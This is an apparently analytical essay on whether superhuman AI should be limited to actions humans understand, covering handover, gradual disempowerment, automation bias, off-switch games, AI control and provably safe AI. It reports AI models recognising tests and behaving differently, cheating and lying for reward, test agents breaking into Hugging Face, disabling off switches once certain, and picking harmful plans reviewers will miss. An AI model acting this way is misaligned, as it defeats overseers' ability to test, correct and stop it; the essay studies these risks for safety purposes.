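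I don't think all of the usual case against autocrats carries over to AI. Much of it is that autocrats serve themselves, which a well-aligned AI would not do. The claim that people should govern themselves, even when this leaves them worse off in other ways, does carry over, but it repeats the first premise. His "never" makes the limit permanent, but the limit is on rule by AI, not on actions that people can't understand.

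Amodei objects much less to automating single tasks, such as designing a drug, than to government by AI. However, Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, comments that the industry finds the two increasingly difficult to separate. Amodei expects automation to save many lives, but he doesn't think it will be safe for Anthropic's model Claude to build its own successors without meaningful human supervision or understanding. He adds that people may want to keep some activities for themselves even if AI does them better. The understandability rule ignores his distinction between single tasks and government, because it would forbid any cancer drug or government that humans couldn't understand.

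The distinction is clear at the extremes but blurred between them. Deciding which patient gets the last hospital bed, for example, is both a life-critical task and a small part of governing. Mills collected earlier remarks in which Amodei said that people will want to turn life-critical decisions over to AI, that AI systems may lead research groups and give orders to humans, and that in one possible future economy AIs would distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people. But Amodei has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

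Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. He also cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community supports handover. The remarks Mills collected seem to me weak evidence about Amodei's own views, since a person can describe a possible economy without recommending it.

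A more damaging criticism, from *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, is that a legitimate democratic process would start by deciding whether to build such powerful AI at all, and nobody has voted on that. In a February interview, Amodei suggested that representative governments might have some input into the document that shapes Claude's values, but said he wouldn't do this today because legislatures are so slow. That is hard to reconcile with a refusal to trade self-determination for efficiency.

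Mowshowitz argues that the leaders who reject handover have no stable alternative, only ideas that are worse or would soon fall apart. This is a problem for everyone who opposes handover, however sincere they are. The understandability rule may be one of the unstable ideas, because competition creates pressure to break it. If so, the argument from self-government could be right about what people stand to lose but offer no way to keep it once a superhuman AI exists. It would then be an argument for not building one, which Mowshowitz favours.

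### What handover could offer

Alexander distinguishes handover from the view that AIs should replace humans or override their interests, which he calls very bad. He defends only the idea that AIs in positions of control might serve human interests well, and he describes five versions of it, from weakest to strongest.

The weakest concerns soldiers. Alexander argues that democracy survives partly because a would-be tyrant needs workers and soldiers, who believe in democracy and would turn on him. If AI replaces both, whoever commands the military AIs could seize power and perhaps never lose it. Dividing command among the president, the speaker of the legislature and the military chiefs would not solve this, because they could agree to share power. Alexander would therefore make AI soldiers loyal to democracy itself. He admits this is a form of handover, because AIs would become the last defence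 of the constitution. But he argues that governments already depend on the consciences of human soldiers in the same way, though that dependence is less final.

This is the best argument for handover from the standpoint of self-government, because the AIs would hold power to keep people in charge. The understandability rule might not even prevent this, since anyone can understand why a soldier, or an AI, would refuse to fire on a parliament.

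In the next version, voters may elect an AI president that cannot lie, wants only to serve them, and agrees with them more closely than any human candidate does. Alexander assumes all this, and Teslo asks how anyone could establish that an AI was so benevolent. Even if someone could, voters who can remove the president after four years would still have some power to steer, which Amodei's comparison with autocracy leaves out. How much power they have depends on how well they can judge the president's record. If they can't follow the president's policies, they can only tell whether life got better or worse, not whether another policy would have done more for them.

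Alexander's third version gives each citizen an AI representative. The citizen trains it on her political opinions, and it votes as she would if she were smarter, better informed and willing to spend thousands of hours negotiating. She can override it on any issue. Alexander has in mind ballot measures like those in California, where an interest group might propose an "End Homelessness Act" that gives one cent to the homeless and 10 billion dollars to the group. If an AI pointed this out, the voter would understand the trick immediately, so she would have more control than she has today. Her power to override is much less useful when the representatives reach a deal that no human can understand.

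The strongest version of the argument applies even if the AI never overrides anyone. As Teslo reads him, Alexander would let a godlike AI arrange the world as it saw fit, once people had satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned. After that, nobody would direct it. A defender might reply that people can freely choose to give up control, as a monk does when he takes a vow of obedience. But a monk can usually leave the monastery, and his vow doesn't bind later generations.

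### Losing influence by steps that anyone can follow

The understandability rule would stop a superhuman AI from acting in ways that nobody can follow, but people could still lose control gradually. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how this could happen without any AI seizing power. Economies, cultures and states have served people's interests partly because they needed people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. Changes in one area also speed up changes in the others. For example, companies that have grown rich through AI can lobby for laws that favour more use of it.

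A rule limiting AI to actions humans can understand would allow people to hand over most of their decisions gradually, because each step can be easy to understand. A health agency might let its AI draft treatment guidelines one year, allocate the budget the next and choose new staff the year after. Each proposal fits on a page, and everyone can see what it would save. If the agency hands over a tenth of its remaining decisions each year, people will be making only about 12% of its decisions after twenty years.

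People who understood each step could also add the steps up, but usually nobody has the job of approving the total. Ball similarly warns in *The Silent Consensus* that people may dislike the overall outcome even if they decide wisely at every stage. Before each new delegation, the agency could state what share of its decisions people would still make. That would help officials who had failed to notice the trend, but it would do little for those who had noticed and believed it was too risky to stop while other agencies or countries went ahead.

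### Routine approval and lost skill

The rule requires that people be able to understand an action, but not that they try to. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested how hard specialists look when a machine has already given an answer. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms for signs of cancer, and showed them a rating for each that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of these ratings wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category for about 80% of the images when the rating shown was right, but for only about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

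The radiologists all knew how to read a mammogram. They were working on old images, so no patient depended on their answers, and they may take more care in the clinic. But real decisions can get even less attention. ProPublica reported in 2023 that, over two months, doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests that a computer system had flagged, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. If it was accurate, the doctors approved the system's decisions without reading them, though they could easily have understood them.

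People who rely on AI for long enough may also lose the ability to judge its work. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked for this effect in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025). Four clinics in Poland had introduced an AI that highlights possible adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The clinics still did some colonoscopies without it, so the researchers could compare doctors' unaided performance before and after they began using AI. Doctors working unaided found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) in the three months before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after.

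The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be small. The researchers also did not control who was examined when, and the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Still, if a few months of help can weaken a skill that doctors had practised for years, an agency that has followed an AI's advice for thirty years may have nobody left who could write that advice or find a mistake in it.

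A defender of the rule can argue that this counts in its favour, because an agency that may use only plans people understand has to keep employing people who can understand them. But those people might only read the AI's explanations and never work anything out themselves, which would probably not maintain their skills. Airlines have a similar problem with autopilots, and in 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged them to have pilots fly by hand more often. The agency could likewise require its specialists to plan some treatments before seeing the AI's suggestions.

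### How much understanding self-government needs

People can govern themselves without understanding how everything works. A country that approves the molecule in Plan B after successful trials knows what it has chosen, and an explanation of the chemistry would add little to its control.

People can govern themselves without foreseeing all the consequences of their choices. In 1900 nobody predicted what the car would do to cities, lungs and the climate. Societies still regulated it, slowly and often badly, with speed limits, seat belts and unleaded petrol. They could do this because they found out what was going wrong and roughly why.

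Some understanding of consequences is necessary, then, but much of it can come later, as long as it comes in time to change course. Plan C makes changing course difficult. If farms start to fail in its sixth year, the ministers won't know which measure to change without upsetting the others, so they must either ask the AI or abandon the whole plan. The option to abandon it gives them crude control, and a country could probably adopt one such plan and still govern itself. It could not abandon fifty of them at once if they covered its food, money, schools and defence. The argument from self-government is therefore a better argument for capping how much of public life runs on plans that nobody understands than for banning every such plan. The cap would have no natural end date, since people would presumably still want to run their own affairs in 2090, but it would allow much that the permanent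 restriction forbids.

Understanding is not sufficient either. The people who agreed with their AI for thirty years understood every proposal. To govern themselves, they would also need real alternatives, the power to refuse, and enough practice in judging proposals to know when to refuse. We can't tell from an unbroken record of agreement whether they have these things, because the AI may have been right each time. The agency could find out more by occasionally slipping a bad plan in among the AI's proposals and counting how often the ministers sign it. Airports use a similar method to check whether baggage screeners are paying attention, projecting images of fake weapons onto their scanners.

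## The argument from uncertainty about an AI's values

The arguments from legitimacy and self-government would apply even if everyone knew the AI to be kind. The argument from uncertainty starts from the possibility that it isn't. If the health agency can't tell whether its AI wants to cure people or has some other aim, it can't accept a plan just because the AI recommends it:

1. Nobody can ever be sure what a superhuman AI values.
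2. So people can't rely on its values, and must judge each of its actions on its own merits.
3. People can judge an action on its merits only if they understand it.
4. So a superhuman AI may carry out only actions that people understand.

The argument should appeal to people who care only about results, because it treats understanding as a way to catch harm. But its third premise is too strong. The agency could learn a lot about Plan B, the molecule nobody can explain, from a proof that it meets a safety specification, though the proof would hold only under a particular model of the body. The premise is more plausible for Plan C, the farming and trade rules, because nobody has such a proof for them.

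### Unresolved and irreducible uncertainty

In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that people would never learn what the stars are made of. He mistook a temporary uncertainty for a permanent one. By 1860 Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen had begun to identify elements in the Sun from dark lines in its light.

The word "ever" turns the first premise into the same kind of prediction about AI. If nobody yet knows how to find out what an AI values, the agency has a reason to follow the understandability rule only until somebody does, so the limit is conditional. The argument supports a permanent limit only if the uncertainty can never be eliminated. Even then, a defender has to show that the remaining uncertainty will be large, since people are never completely certain of anything.

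Rudnick (2019), in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, tries to settle by definition the closely related question of whether humans could ever limit a superintelligence. A superintelligence is more intelligent than every human, and he claims that anyone who can limit what it does must be at least as intelligent as it is, so no human could. The second premise is doubtful. Rudnick himself describes a fungus that takes over an ant's muscles and makes it bite a leaf high in a tree, where the fungus can spread, although the ant is more intelligent. He answers that his premise covers only superintelligence, but that leaves it with very little support. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten pointed out that you can throw a rock where you want without knowing all the physics inside it.

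If Rudnick were right, the understandability rule would be hopeless too, because it is a limit that humans place on a superintelligence. A defender of the rule therefore needs weaker reasons for doubt than Rudnick's.

### Many sets of values fit the same behaviour

Suppose the agency has watched its AI for so long that it can predict everything the AI will do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that even perfect prediction would not establish what the AI wants. They divide an agent into a reward function R, which is what it wants, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour π. An observer sees only π and must infer both p and R from it.

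If the AI keeps curing infections, it could be:

- a competent planner that wants infections to end
- a hopeless planner that wants infections to spread and always picks the worst means to that end
- a machine that wants nothing and acts this way regardless
- a machine that wants only to perform exactly these actions, with no further goal

The second explanation reverses both the planner and the reward function of the first. If −p is the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite, then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so the behaviour is identical.

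When explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Reversing both parts of an explanation adds only a few characters to its program. The last two explanations are among the simplest of all because they contain little except the behaviour itself. These results assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the right answer was very short. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that an observer needs assumptions about what agents want or how they plan, and that no amount of observation can supply them.

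The result concerns AI systems that try to learn what humans want. In that setting a wrong guess can do great harm, because whatever the AI does, its loss under some possible set of human wants is at least half the worst possible loss. Using the result to doubt an AI's own values extends it, and weakens it in one respect. People know roughly how developers trained the AI and have seen it succeed at many different tasks, so they can reasonably assume that it is good at getting what it wants, which rules out the hopeless planner.

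But an AI that has entirely different goals, and cures infections so that people will trust it, is also a good planner. The agency could tell it from an honest AI only by seeing what it does when it no longer needs anybody's trust, and by then it may be too late to correct it.

People face the same problem with each other. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that humans often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must already share assumptions that they couldn't have learned just by watching behavior. If the theorem meant that nobody could know an AI's values, it would also mean that nobody could know what their spouse wants. The more serious worry is that these shared assumptions come from living among humans and may not fit a mind produced by training. Researchers might find better assumptions for such minds, so the theorem doesn't show that this uncertainty can't be reduced.

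### Tests that an AI can recognise

The agency could also test its AI. By the same calculation as for the AI's 300 completed plans, 1,000 trials without a serious failure would put the failure rate in similar cases below about 0.3%. But if the AI can tell a trial from a real case, that estimate doesn't apply to real cases, because the AI could behave differently in them.

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) based a policy proposal on this problem, focusing on AI systems that plan over long periods much more effectively than people. If such a system aims to maximise a reward that humans can withhold, it has a strong incentive to stop them from withholding it. They thought tests were unlikely to reveal this in a sufficiently capable system, and proposed prohibiting developers from building such a system.

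Michael Cohen, the lead author, told the Center for AI Policy's podcast that testers might trick a system into thinking it had a real chance to escape, and shut it down if it tried. This would work until a system saw through the trick, realised it had to pass to be deployed, and behaved well. Researchers could publish hundreds of papers showing that the method worked on the best systems of the day, and none would apply to that system. Cohen said the rules should relax once better science lets people be confident that such systems are safe, so he is not asking for a permanent limit.

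In 2025, AI models were already fairly good at recognising tests. Joe Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), asked models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from ordinary use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. *Position* (2025), a paper on regulating AI agents, raises the possibility that agents will behave harmlessly only in tests.

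Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) that recognising a test makes models less likely to break rules covertly. They trained OpenAI's model o3 not to break rules covertly, and its rate of doing so across 26 tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may have come from models getting better at noticing tests.

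How much the agency learns from a clean record depends on how likely an AI with a hidden aim would be to fail a trial. Suppose the agency starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that its AI has a hidden aim, and assumes that an honest AI would pass every trial. If an AI with a hidden aim had a 1% chance of revealing it in each trial, it would pass all 1,000 trials only about once in 23,000 attempts, so a clean record should lower the agency's estimate to about 1 in 200,000. If such an AI would never reveal its aim, the estimate should stay at 10% however many trials the AI passes.

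Testers can make it harder for an AI to recognise a test by replaying real requests exactly as they arrived. An AI that receives a doctor's question about one patient may be unable to tell that the doctor asked it last year. But nobody can replay a world in which the AI is reorganising farm trade across many countries. Doubts about testing are therefore much harder to resolve for actions on that scale than for everyday medicine, yet the understandability rule would apply equally strictly to both.

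Testing an AI can itself be dangerous. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Cohen was a fellow, asks how anyone can find out whether an AI would escape human control without giving it the chance. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked.

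Christiano, who now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, discussed the attack in the Hinton Lectures, speaking only for himself. He said it unfolded almost as an attempted AI takeover would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles or aim to take over completely. The attack also gives some reason for optimism about testing, because these agents did not wait until deployment to show what they were like.

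### No program can check every program

Computer science seems to offer a firmer reason to make the limit permanent. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues used this to prove that no program can always correctly determine whether another program will harm people.

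The proof starts with any program T and builds a new program that first runs T in isolation and then, if T stops, does something harmful. The new program harms people exactly when T stops. Anyone with a perfect harm-checker could therefore find out whether T stops, and Turing showed that nobody can do this for every T.

To apply the result to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. They accept that engineers can verify restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains, but they think a machine that helps with epidemics or poverty can't be so restricted. They also quote the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who wrote in 2012 that people should never let an AI out of confinement. This permanent limit is stricter than the understandability rule, because it would keep even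 Plan A's AI confined.

Yampolskiy himself noted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the proof covers only arbitrary programs. Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk explained in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that some programs are still plainly safe, such as one that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Developers want to know whether their particular system is safe, and they could design it not to run arbitrary programs.

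The theorem also rules out only a checker that always answers and is never wrong. A checker that is never wrong but sometimes answers "don't know" is still possible. If the agency rejected every plan that got this answer, it would lose some good plans but approve no harmful ones. The understandability rule works this way, with people as the checker. So the theorem rules out neither the rule nor Plan B's proof.

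In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) describe two ways to use this freedom. Developers could start with parts they have proved aligned and combine them only in ways that preserve alignment. Or they could add a second program, the judge, which inspects each of the AI's outputs and replaces any bad one with a harmless default. The judge works only if the AI always stops and produces an output to inspect. An agent that runs a language model in a loop might never stop, so the developers would have to cap the number of steps.

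The filter guarantees only what the judge can recognise. Melo and colleagues say the main practical difficulty is defining the judge. For Plan C, the judge would have to recognise good and bad arrangements of world trade, which is the problem the agency started with.

Alfonseca and colleagues concede that people could in practice decide whether a machine is harmful with an arbitrarily small error rate, though never zero. In an earlier version of the paper (2016), they pointed out that people run billions of programs without proof that they are safe, yet are confident for all practical purposes that they are. They were not sure that this confidence should extend to a superintelligence.

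Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, combines the undecidability result with four other limits. One is that an AI cannot in general prove that a more powerful successor is reliable, so the guarantees for a system that keeps improving itself will eventually fail to cover its newer versions. Haider thinks these limits make complete control impossible, but recommends managing the risks and adapting oversight to them. Someone can therefore accept that certainty will never be possible without concluding that the restriction should be permanent.

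### The off-switch game

People who can't be sure what an AI values might at least want it to let them stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when an AI would have a reason to allow this. In their model, the AI wants whatever is good for a human but doesn't know exactly what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or defer by proposing the action and letting the human decide whether to stop it.

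Suppose an action would be worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The expected value of each choice is:

| What the AI does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Acts at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 |
| Defers to a human who always judges correctly | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |
| Defers to a human who judges at random | half of −2 = −1 |

A human with perfect judgement allows the good action and stops the bad one, so deferring to them is by far the best choice. Deferring is worse than switching off, though, if the human decides by flipping a coin. If the human is right with probability q, deferring is worth 14q − 8, so it is better than switching off only when q is above about 57%.

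Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an AI with this aim never loses by deferring to a rational human. If the human stops an action, that is evidence the action was bad, so stopping it serves the AI's own aim. They contrasted this with a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has no uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler is unable to judge, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

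They also modelled a human who makes occasional mistakes, but fewer as the stakes rise. With one plausible setting, this human would wrongly stop the +10 action about 12% of the time and wrongly allow the −20 action only about 2% of the time. Deferring would then be worth about 5.1, almost as much as with perfect judgement. The model fits shoppers reasonably well, since they take more care when buying a house than a sandwich. It fits Plan C badly, because larger plans have more complicated effects, and ministers may be least reliable when a mistake would do the most harm.

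So deferring helps only when the human can tell good actions from bad ones. This supports the third premise, except that, as before, the human doesn't have to understand the action. A human who reached the right verdict by checking a certificate would also get the value of 6.

The game doesn't support the first premise, because it assumes that the AI wants what is good for people. An AI with a different aim would gain nothing from a human veto. But the same numbers can describe the agency's choice. If the agency thinks the AI's plan has a 60% chance of being good, approving it blindly is worth −2, refusing it is worth 0, and understanding it well enough to judge is worth 6. If the chance were 90%, blind approval would be worth 7, and refusing a plan just because nobody understood it would give up that value. Whether a passed test justifies taking that risk depends on how bad and how lasting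 the failures could be.

### An AI that has learned enough

An AI that watches people for years will become more certain of what they want, which weakens its reason to defer. In the next table, the values stay at +10 and −20 while the AI's confidence that the action is good rises. The third column shows how much the AI gains by deferring to a perfect judge instead of taking the best alternative. The last column shows how often a human must be right for deferring to be worthwhile.

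| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Gain from deferring to a perfect judge | Accuracy the human needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 57% |
| 90% | 7 | 2 | 82% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 0.2 | 98% |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 100% |

An AI that defers to humans only in order to learn will stop deferring once it has learned all it can. If it is 99% confident that it is right, it will act rather than ask a human who is right 97% of the time, and at 100% it gains nothing by asking anyone. Yudkowsky called this the problem of fully updated deference.

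Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognised a version of the problem. In their game, the human's decision is the AI's only source of information about what the human wants. They wrote that an AI with other sources might disable its off switch, consult those sources, and then decide for itself. Later studies of the game confirm that the AI's uncertainty is essential. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, when the human's rationality is limited, the AI will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

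Developers might try to keep the AI permanently unsure, but *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that an AI with too much doubt defers so often that it becomes too inefficient to be useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found that this inefficiency grows with the number of actions the AI can choose from. An AI that can plan farming for whole countries has a great many actions to choose from.

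If the AI is sure and right, acting without permission denies people a say but otherwise does them good, but if it is sure and wrong, it will stop listening just when people most need to correct it. People should require it to submit its plans because they can't tell which is the case, and they may remain uncertain long after the AI has become sure.

Developers would have to make the AI follow the understandability rule even when it was certain that an exception would help, which is difficult. Nate Soares and colleagues studied AI systems designed to be indifferent to whether people switch them off. Haider explains that such a system would not make even a tiny sacrifice to keep its off switch working, or to make sure that its successors had one.

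### Grounds for trusting an AI anyway

Besides observing an AI's behaviour, researchers can try to find out what it is doing from its internal workings, an approach called interpretability. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting known errors in the system that scored its answers, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth failed when it could only send the model questions and read its replies.

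The same kind of research may help when models recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that when researchers suppressed internal activity associated with recognising a test, the model misbehaved more often in some cases. This gives testers a way to estimate how much of a model's good behaviour depends on recognising the test.

These experiments fall far short of reading the values of a superhuman AI. Marks's team planted the objective themselves, and the model wasn't capable enough to hide it from experts with full access. But the experiments give people evidence that they can't get by observing behaviour alone. Anyone defending "ever" would have to show that such methods will always fail on more capable systems, and the theorems about behaviour and arbitrary programs don't show that.

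A long track record is weaker evidence because someone with bad aims can behave well for years before acting on them. Someone using the name Jia Tan did useful work for more than two years on XZ Utils, a widely used program for compressing files, and became one of its maintainers. In early 2024 they added a back door that would have given an attacker access to a great many computers. An engineer, Andres Freund, found it after noticing that his logins were taking half a second longer than usual. AI developers also replace their models often, so the agency would probably switch to a new model before the old one had built up thirty years of good conduct.

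Another reason for caution, according to Christiano, is that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. A fall in detected cheating could therefore mean that a model is cheating less or that it is being caught less often. Christiano thinks no available fix is reliable yet and argues for slowing down now, but he also runs a research centre that is looking for a better fix.

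Developers could try to make the AI's values matter less. Cohen described a design for an AI that works in a sealed room and cares only about the reward it gets before the door opens. It would have no motive to seize power outside, because nothing that happened there could affect its reward. But it would also have no motive to make its plans good, as long as they impressed the person in the room. If it proposed Plan C, somebody would still have to judge whether the plan would work.

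A stronger objection is that people already trust other people on similar evidence. Nobody can see into a surgeon's mind, and patients don't insist on understanding every cut. They rely on her training, her record and her colleagues' opinion. If that is enough to justify trusting her, it is unclear why an AI with a better record should need more.

One answer is that people have stronger grounds for trusting a surgeon than they usually state. She has a human brain and grew up among humans, so the assumptions people use to understand each other probably apply to her. She can also lose her licence or go to prison. Rudnick cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett's point that people have no such penalty for an AI that breaks a promise, since it could keep copies of itself in many places. A flaw in an AI model is also present in every copy at once, whereas a bad surgeon harms only her own patients.

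People trust a few humans with great power without proof that their values are good. The president of the United States, for example, can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's agreement. That arrangement is alarming, and many people would like to change it, so it is a poor reason to create another like it. But the comparison suggests that the amount of evidence people need that an AI has good values should depend on how much harm it could do. The permanent restriction applies the same standard to every action, whether the AI is choosing an antibiotic for one patient or reorganising a continent's farms.

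### Harmful plans that people can understand

Even if the agency follows the rule, an AI with a harmful aim can still do harm through plans that people seem to understand. It might propose a version of Plan A whose last drug is one that hospitals reserve for patients whom nothing else can help. The sequence cures people as the specialist expects, but after millions of patients have taken it, resistance spreads and the reserve drug stops working. The specialist was capable of foreseeing this, but she would have had to think of it herself while reading a protocol that answered all her questions.

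A defender of the rule can say that she didn't really understand the plan, because the rule requires people to understand the consequences too. That defends the rule by definition, but the agency still has to rely on her report that she understood. People are poor judges of their own understanding. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002), in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, asked people to rate how well they understood everyday things such as zips and flush toilets. They lowered their ratings after trying to write out explanations.

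A reviewer's accuracy with ordinary plans is also weak evidence of how well she would do against an AI that is looking for her mistakes. Catching 999 of every 1,000 harmful plans would be excellent protection against accidents. But an AI that could predict her reactions might draft 10,000 harmful plans in private, pick out the ten or so it expects her to miss, and submit one of those.

Entrants in the Underhanded C Contest wrote short, readable programs that looked innocent to other programmers but did something malicious. In 2015 the task was to sabotage software for inspecting nuclear warheads so that it would sometimes accept a fake. The judges knew that every entry contained a trick, but the agency's reviewers would not know whether the code they checked had one.

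The rule would still take away many of a hostile AI's options. The AI couldn't use a mechanism that no human can follow, and investigators who could read its plan would have a better chance of finding out what went wrong. In *AI Control* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues studied how to make this kind of review more effective. They had GPT-4 write programs and assumed it might be trying to insert back doors. A weaker model that they trusted flagged or rewrote suspicious code, and people checked a small number of the programs.

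This method can be used without knowing what the stronger model values, but people must be able to recognise a back door. GPT-4 was also not much more capable than the model that supervised it, whereas the agency would use a far weaker system to supervise a superhuman one. The agency's reviewers would have to look for tricks that no person had thought of.

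## Plans that must be proved safe before they are carried out

If reviewers can miss a trick in a plan they think they understand, the health agency might want stronger assurance than their opinion. Some harms are also irreversible, so finding a mistake afterwards may not help. These are two reasons to require proof that a superhuman AI's plan is safe before anyone carries it out.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of proposals in which people use an AI's output only after a proof that it meets a safety specification, relative to a model of the world. The paper compares advanced AI with aircraft and nuclear power plants, which have to meet exceptionally strict safety standards. It also reports that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but that failures fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers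 had a better theory of bridges.

Dalrymple and colleagues think tests alone can't give people this much confidence in AI. Testers examined ChatGPT for several months before its release, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day.

### How the check works

The agency would go through four steps:

1. People write a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
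2. They build a world model, which predicts what an action would do.
3. An AI proposes a plan, and it or another program searches for a proof that the plan meets the specification according to the world model.
4. A verifier checks the proof, and the agency uses the plan only if the proof passes.

The agency needs a world model because the harm it fears would happen in patients, outside the computer. Without that model, the agency could prove that the molecule in Plan B has fewer than 60 atoms, but not that the molecule won't damage a patient's kidneys.

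The proof doesn't have to show that harm is impossible. It can establish a limit on the risk:

P(serious harm | plan, M) ≤ δ

Here M is the world model and δ is the highest risk that people are willing to accept. Ideally, Dalrymple and colleagues would have society set this limit through collective deliberation. They also want M to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and to err on the side of including too many possibilities.

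"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades each component by how much safety it would provide. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect is a weak world model. A set of cause-and-effect models that human specialists have fully audited is much better, and a model that someone has proved faithful to the laws of physics is better still. Verification ranges from improvised tests to a proof short enough for people to read. Tests give a strong guarantee only if the testers can calculate how much they have not covered.

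### What a bound of one in a million leaves out

Suppose the agency receives a proof that, according to the world model, the molecule in Plan B has less than a one-in-a-million chance of killing a patient or permanently damaging her heart, liver or kidneys. If ten million people take it, the agency should expect fewer than ten such cases.

But the model omits the fact that the molecule blocks an enzyme that breaks down a common cholesterol drug. The drug builds up in the blood, muscle starts to break down, and the debris damages the kidneys. The antibiotic clarithromycin can do this to people who take the cholesterol drug simvastatin. If 5% of the agency's patients take the cholesterol drug, and one in 500 of those suffers lasting kidney damage, the risk across all patients is 0.05 × 0.002 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000, which is 100 times the proved limit. Among ten million patients, the molecule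 would cause lasting kidney damage in about 1,000.

Every line of the proof is correct. The agency could run it through five more verifiers and find nothing wrong, because the mistake is in the description of the body. A cautious agency would therefore add the risk of such a mistake:

P(serious harm) ≤ δ + P(M is wrong in a way that matters)

If the agency thinks there is a 1% chance of an error like the missing enzyme, its estimate of the total risk is about 1%. Tightening the proof's bound from one in a million to one in a billion would barely change that estimate, so the agency should spend its money on improving the model instead.

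Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar calculation for plans that take time. If the probability that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, the guarantee holds for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 1,000 per day, this minimum is 99.3% for a week's course of tablets, 69% for a year and 2.6% for ten years. Plan C, the farming and trade plan, would run for many years.

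The specification can be incomplete too. Some older antibiotics cause deafness, and a molecule that deafened one patient in 100 could satisfy a specification that covers only death and damage to the heart, liver and kidneys.

### What people would still have to understand

Dalrymple and colleagues say that people need to understand only the program that checks the proof, which can be as short as a few hundred lines, and not the AI or the proof itself. They say checking a proof is much easier than finding one, just as a needle in a haystack is much easier to recognise than to find.

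People still have to understand the specification and the world model, though. Nora Ammann took over from David Dalrymple in 2026 as director of a British research programme based on these ideas. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis, she argues that trust concentrates in specifications and assumptions as machines do more of the proving, so people have to understand and audit them carefully.

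| What people must understand | Understandability rule | Guaranteed safe AI |
|---|---|---|
| How the plan works | Yes | No |
| The AI that produced it | No | No |
| The proof | No proof required | No |
| The program that checks the proof | No proof required | Yes |
| The safety specification | None required | Yes |
| The world model | None required | Yes, ideally |

The agency could therefore use Plan B, which the strict rule forbids, and even Plan C if somebody produced an adequate model and proof. It could not use Plan A until someone wrote a proof for it.

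Requiring people to understand the model used in the proofs, rather than every action, could save a lot of work. Suppose specialists spend five years auditing a model of the human body. An AI could then use the model to prove a thousand molecules safe, whereas under the strict rule people would have to work out how each one acts. However, if the specialists miss an error in the model, such as a missing enzyme, all thousand proofs will rely on it.

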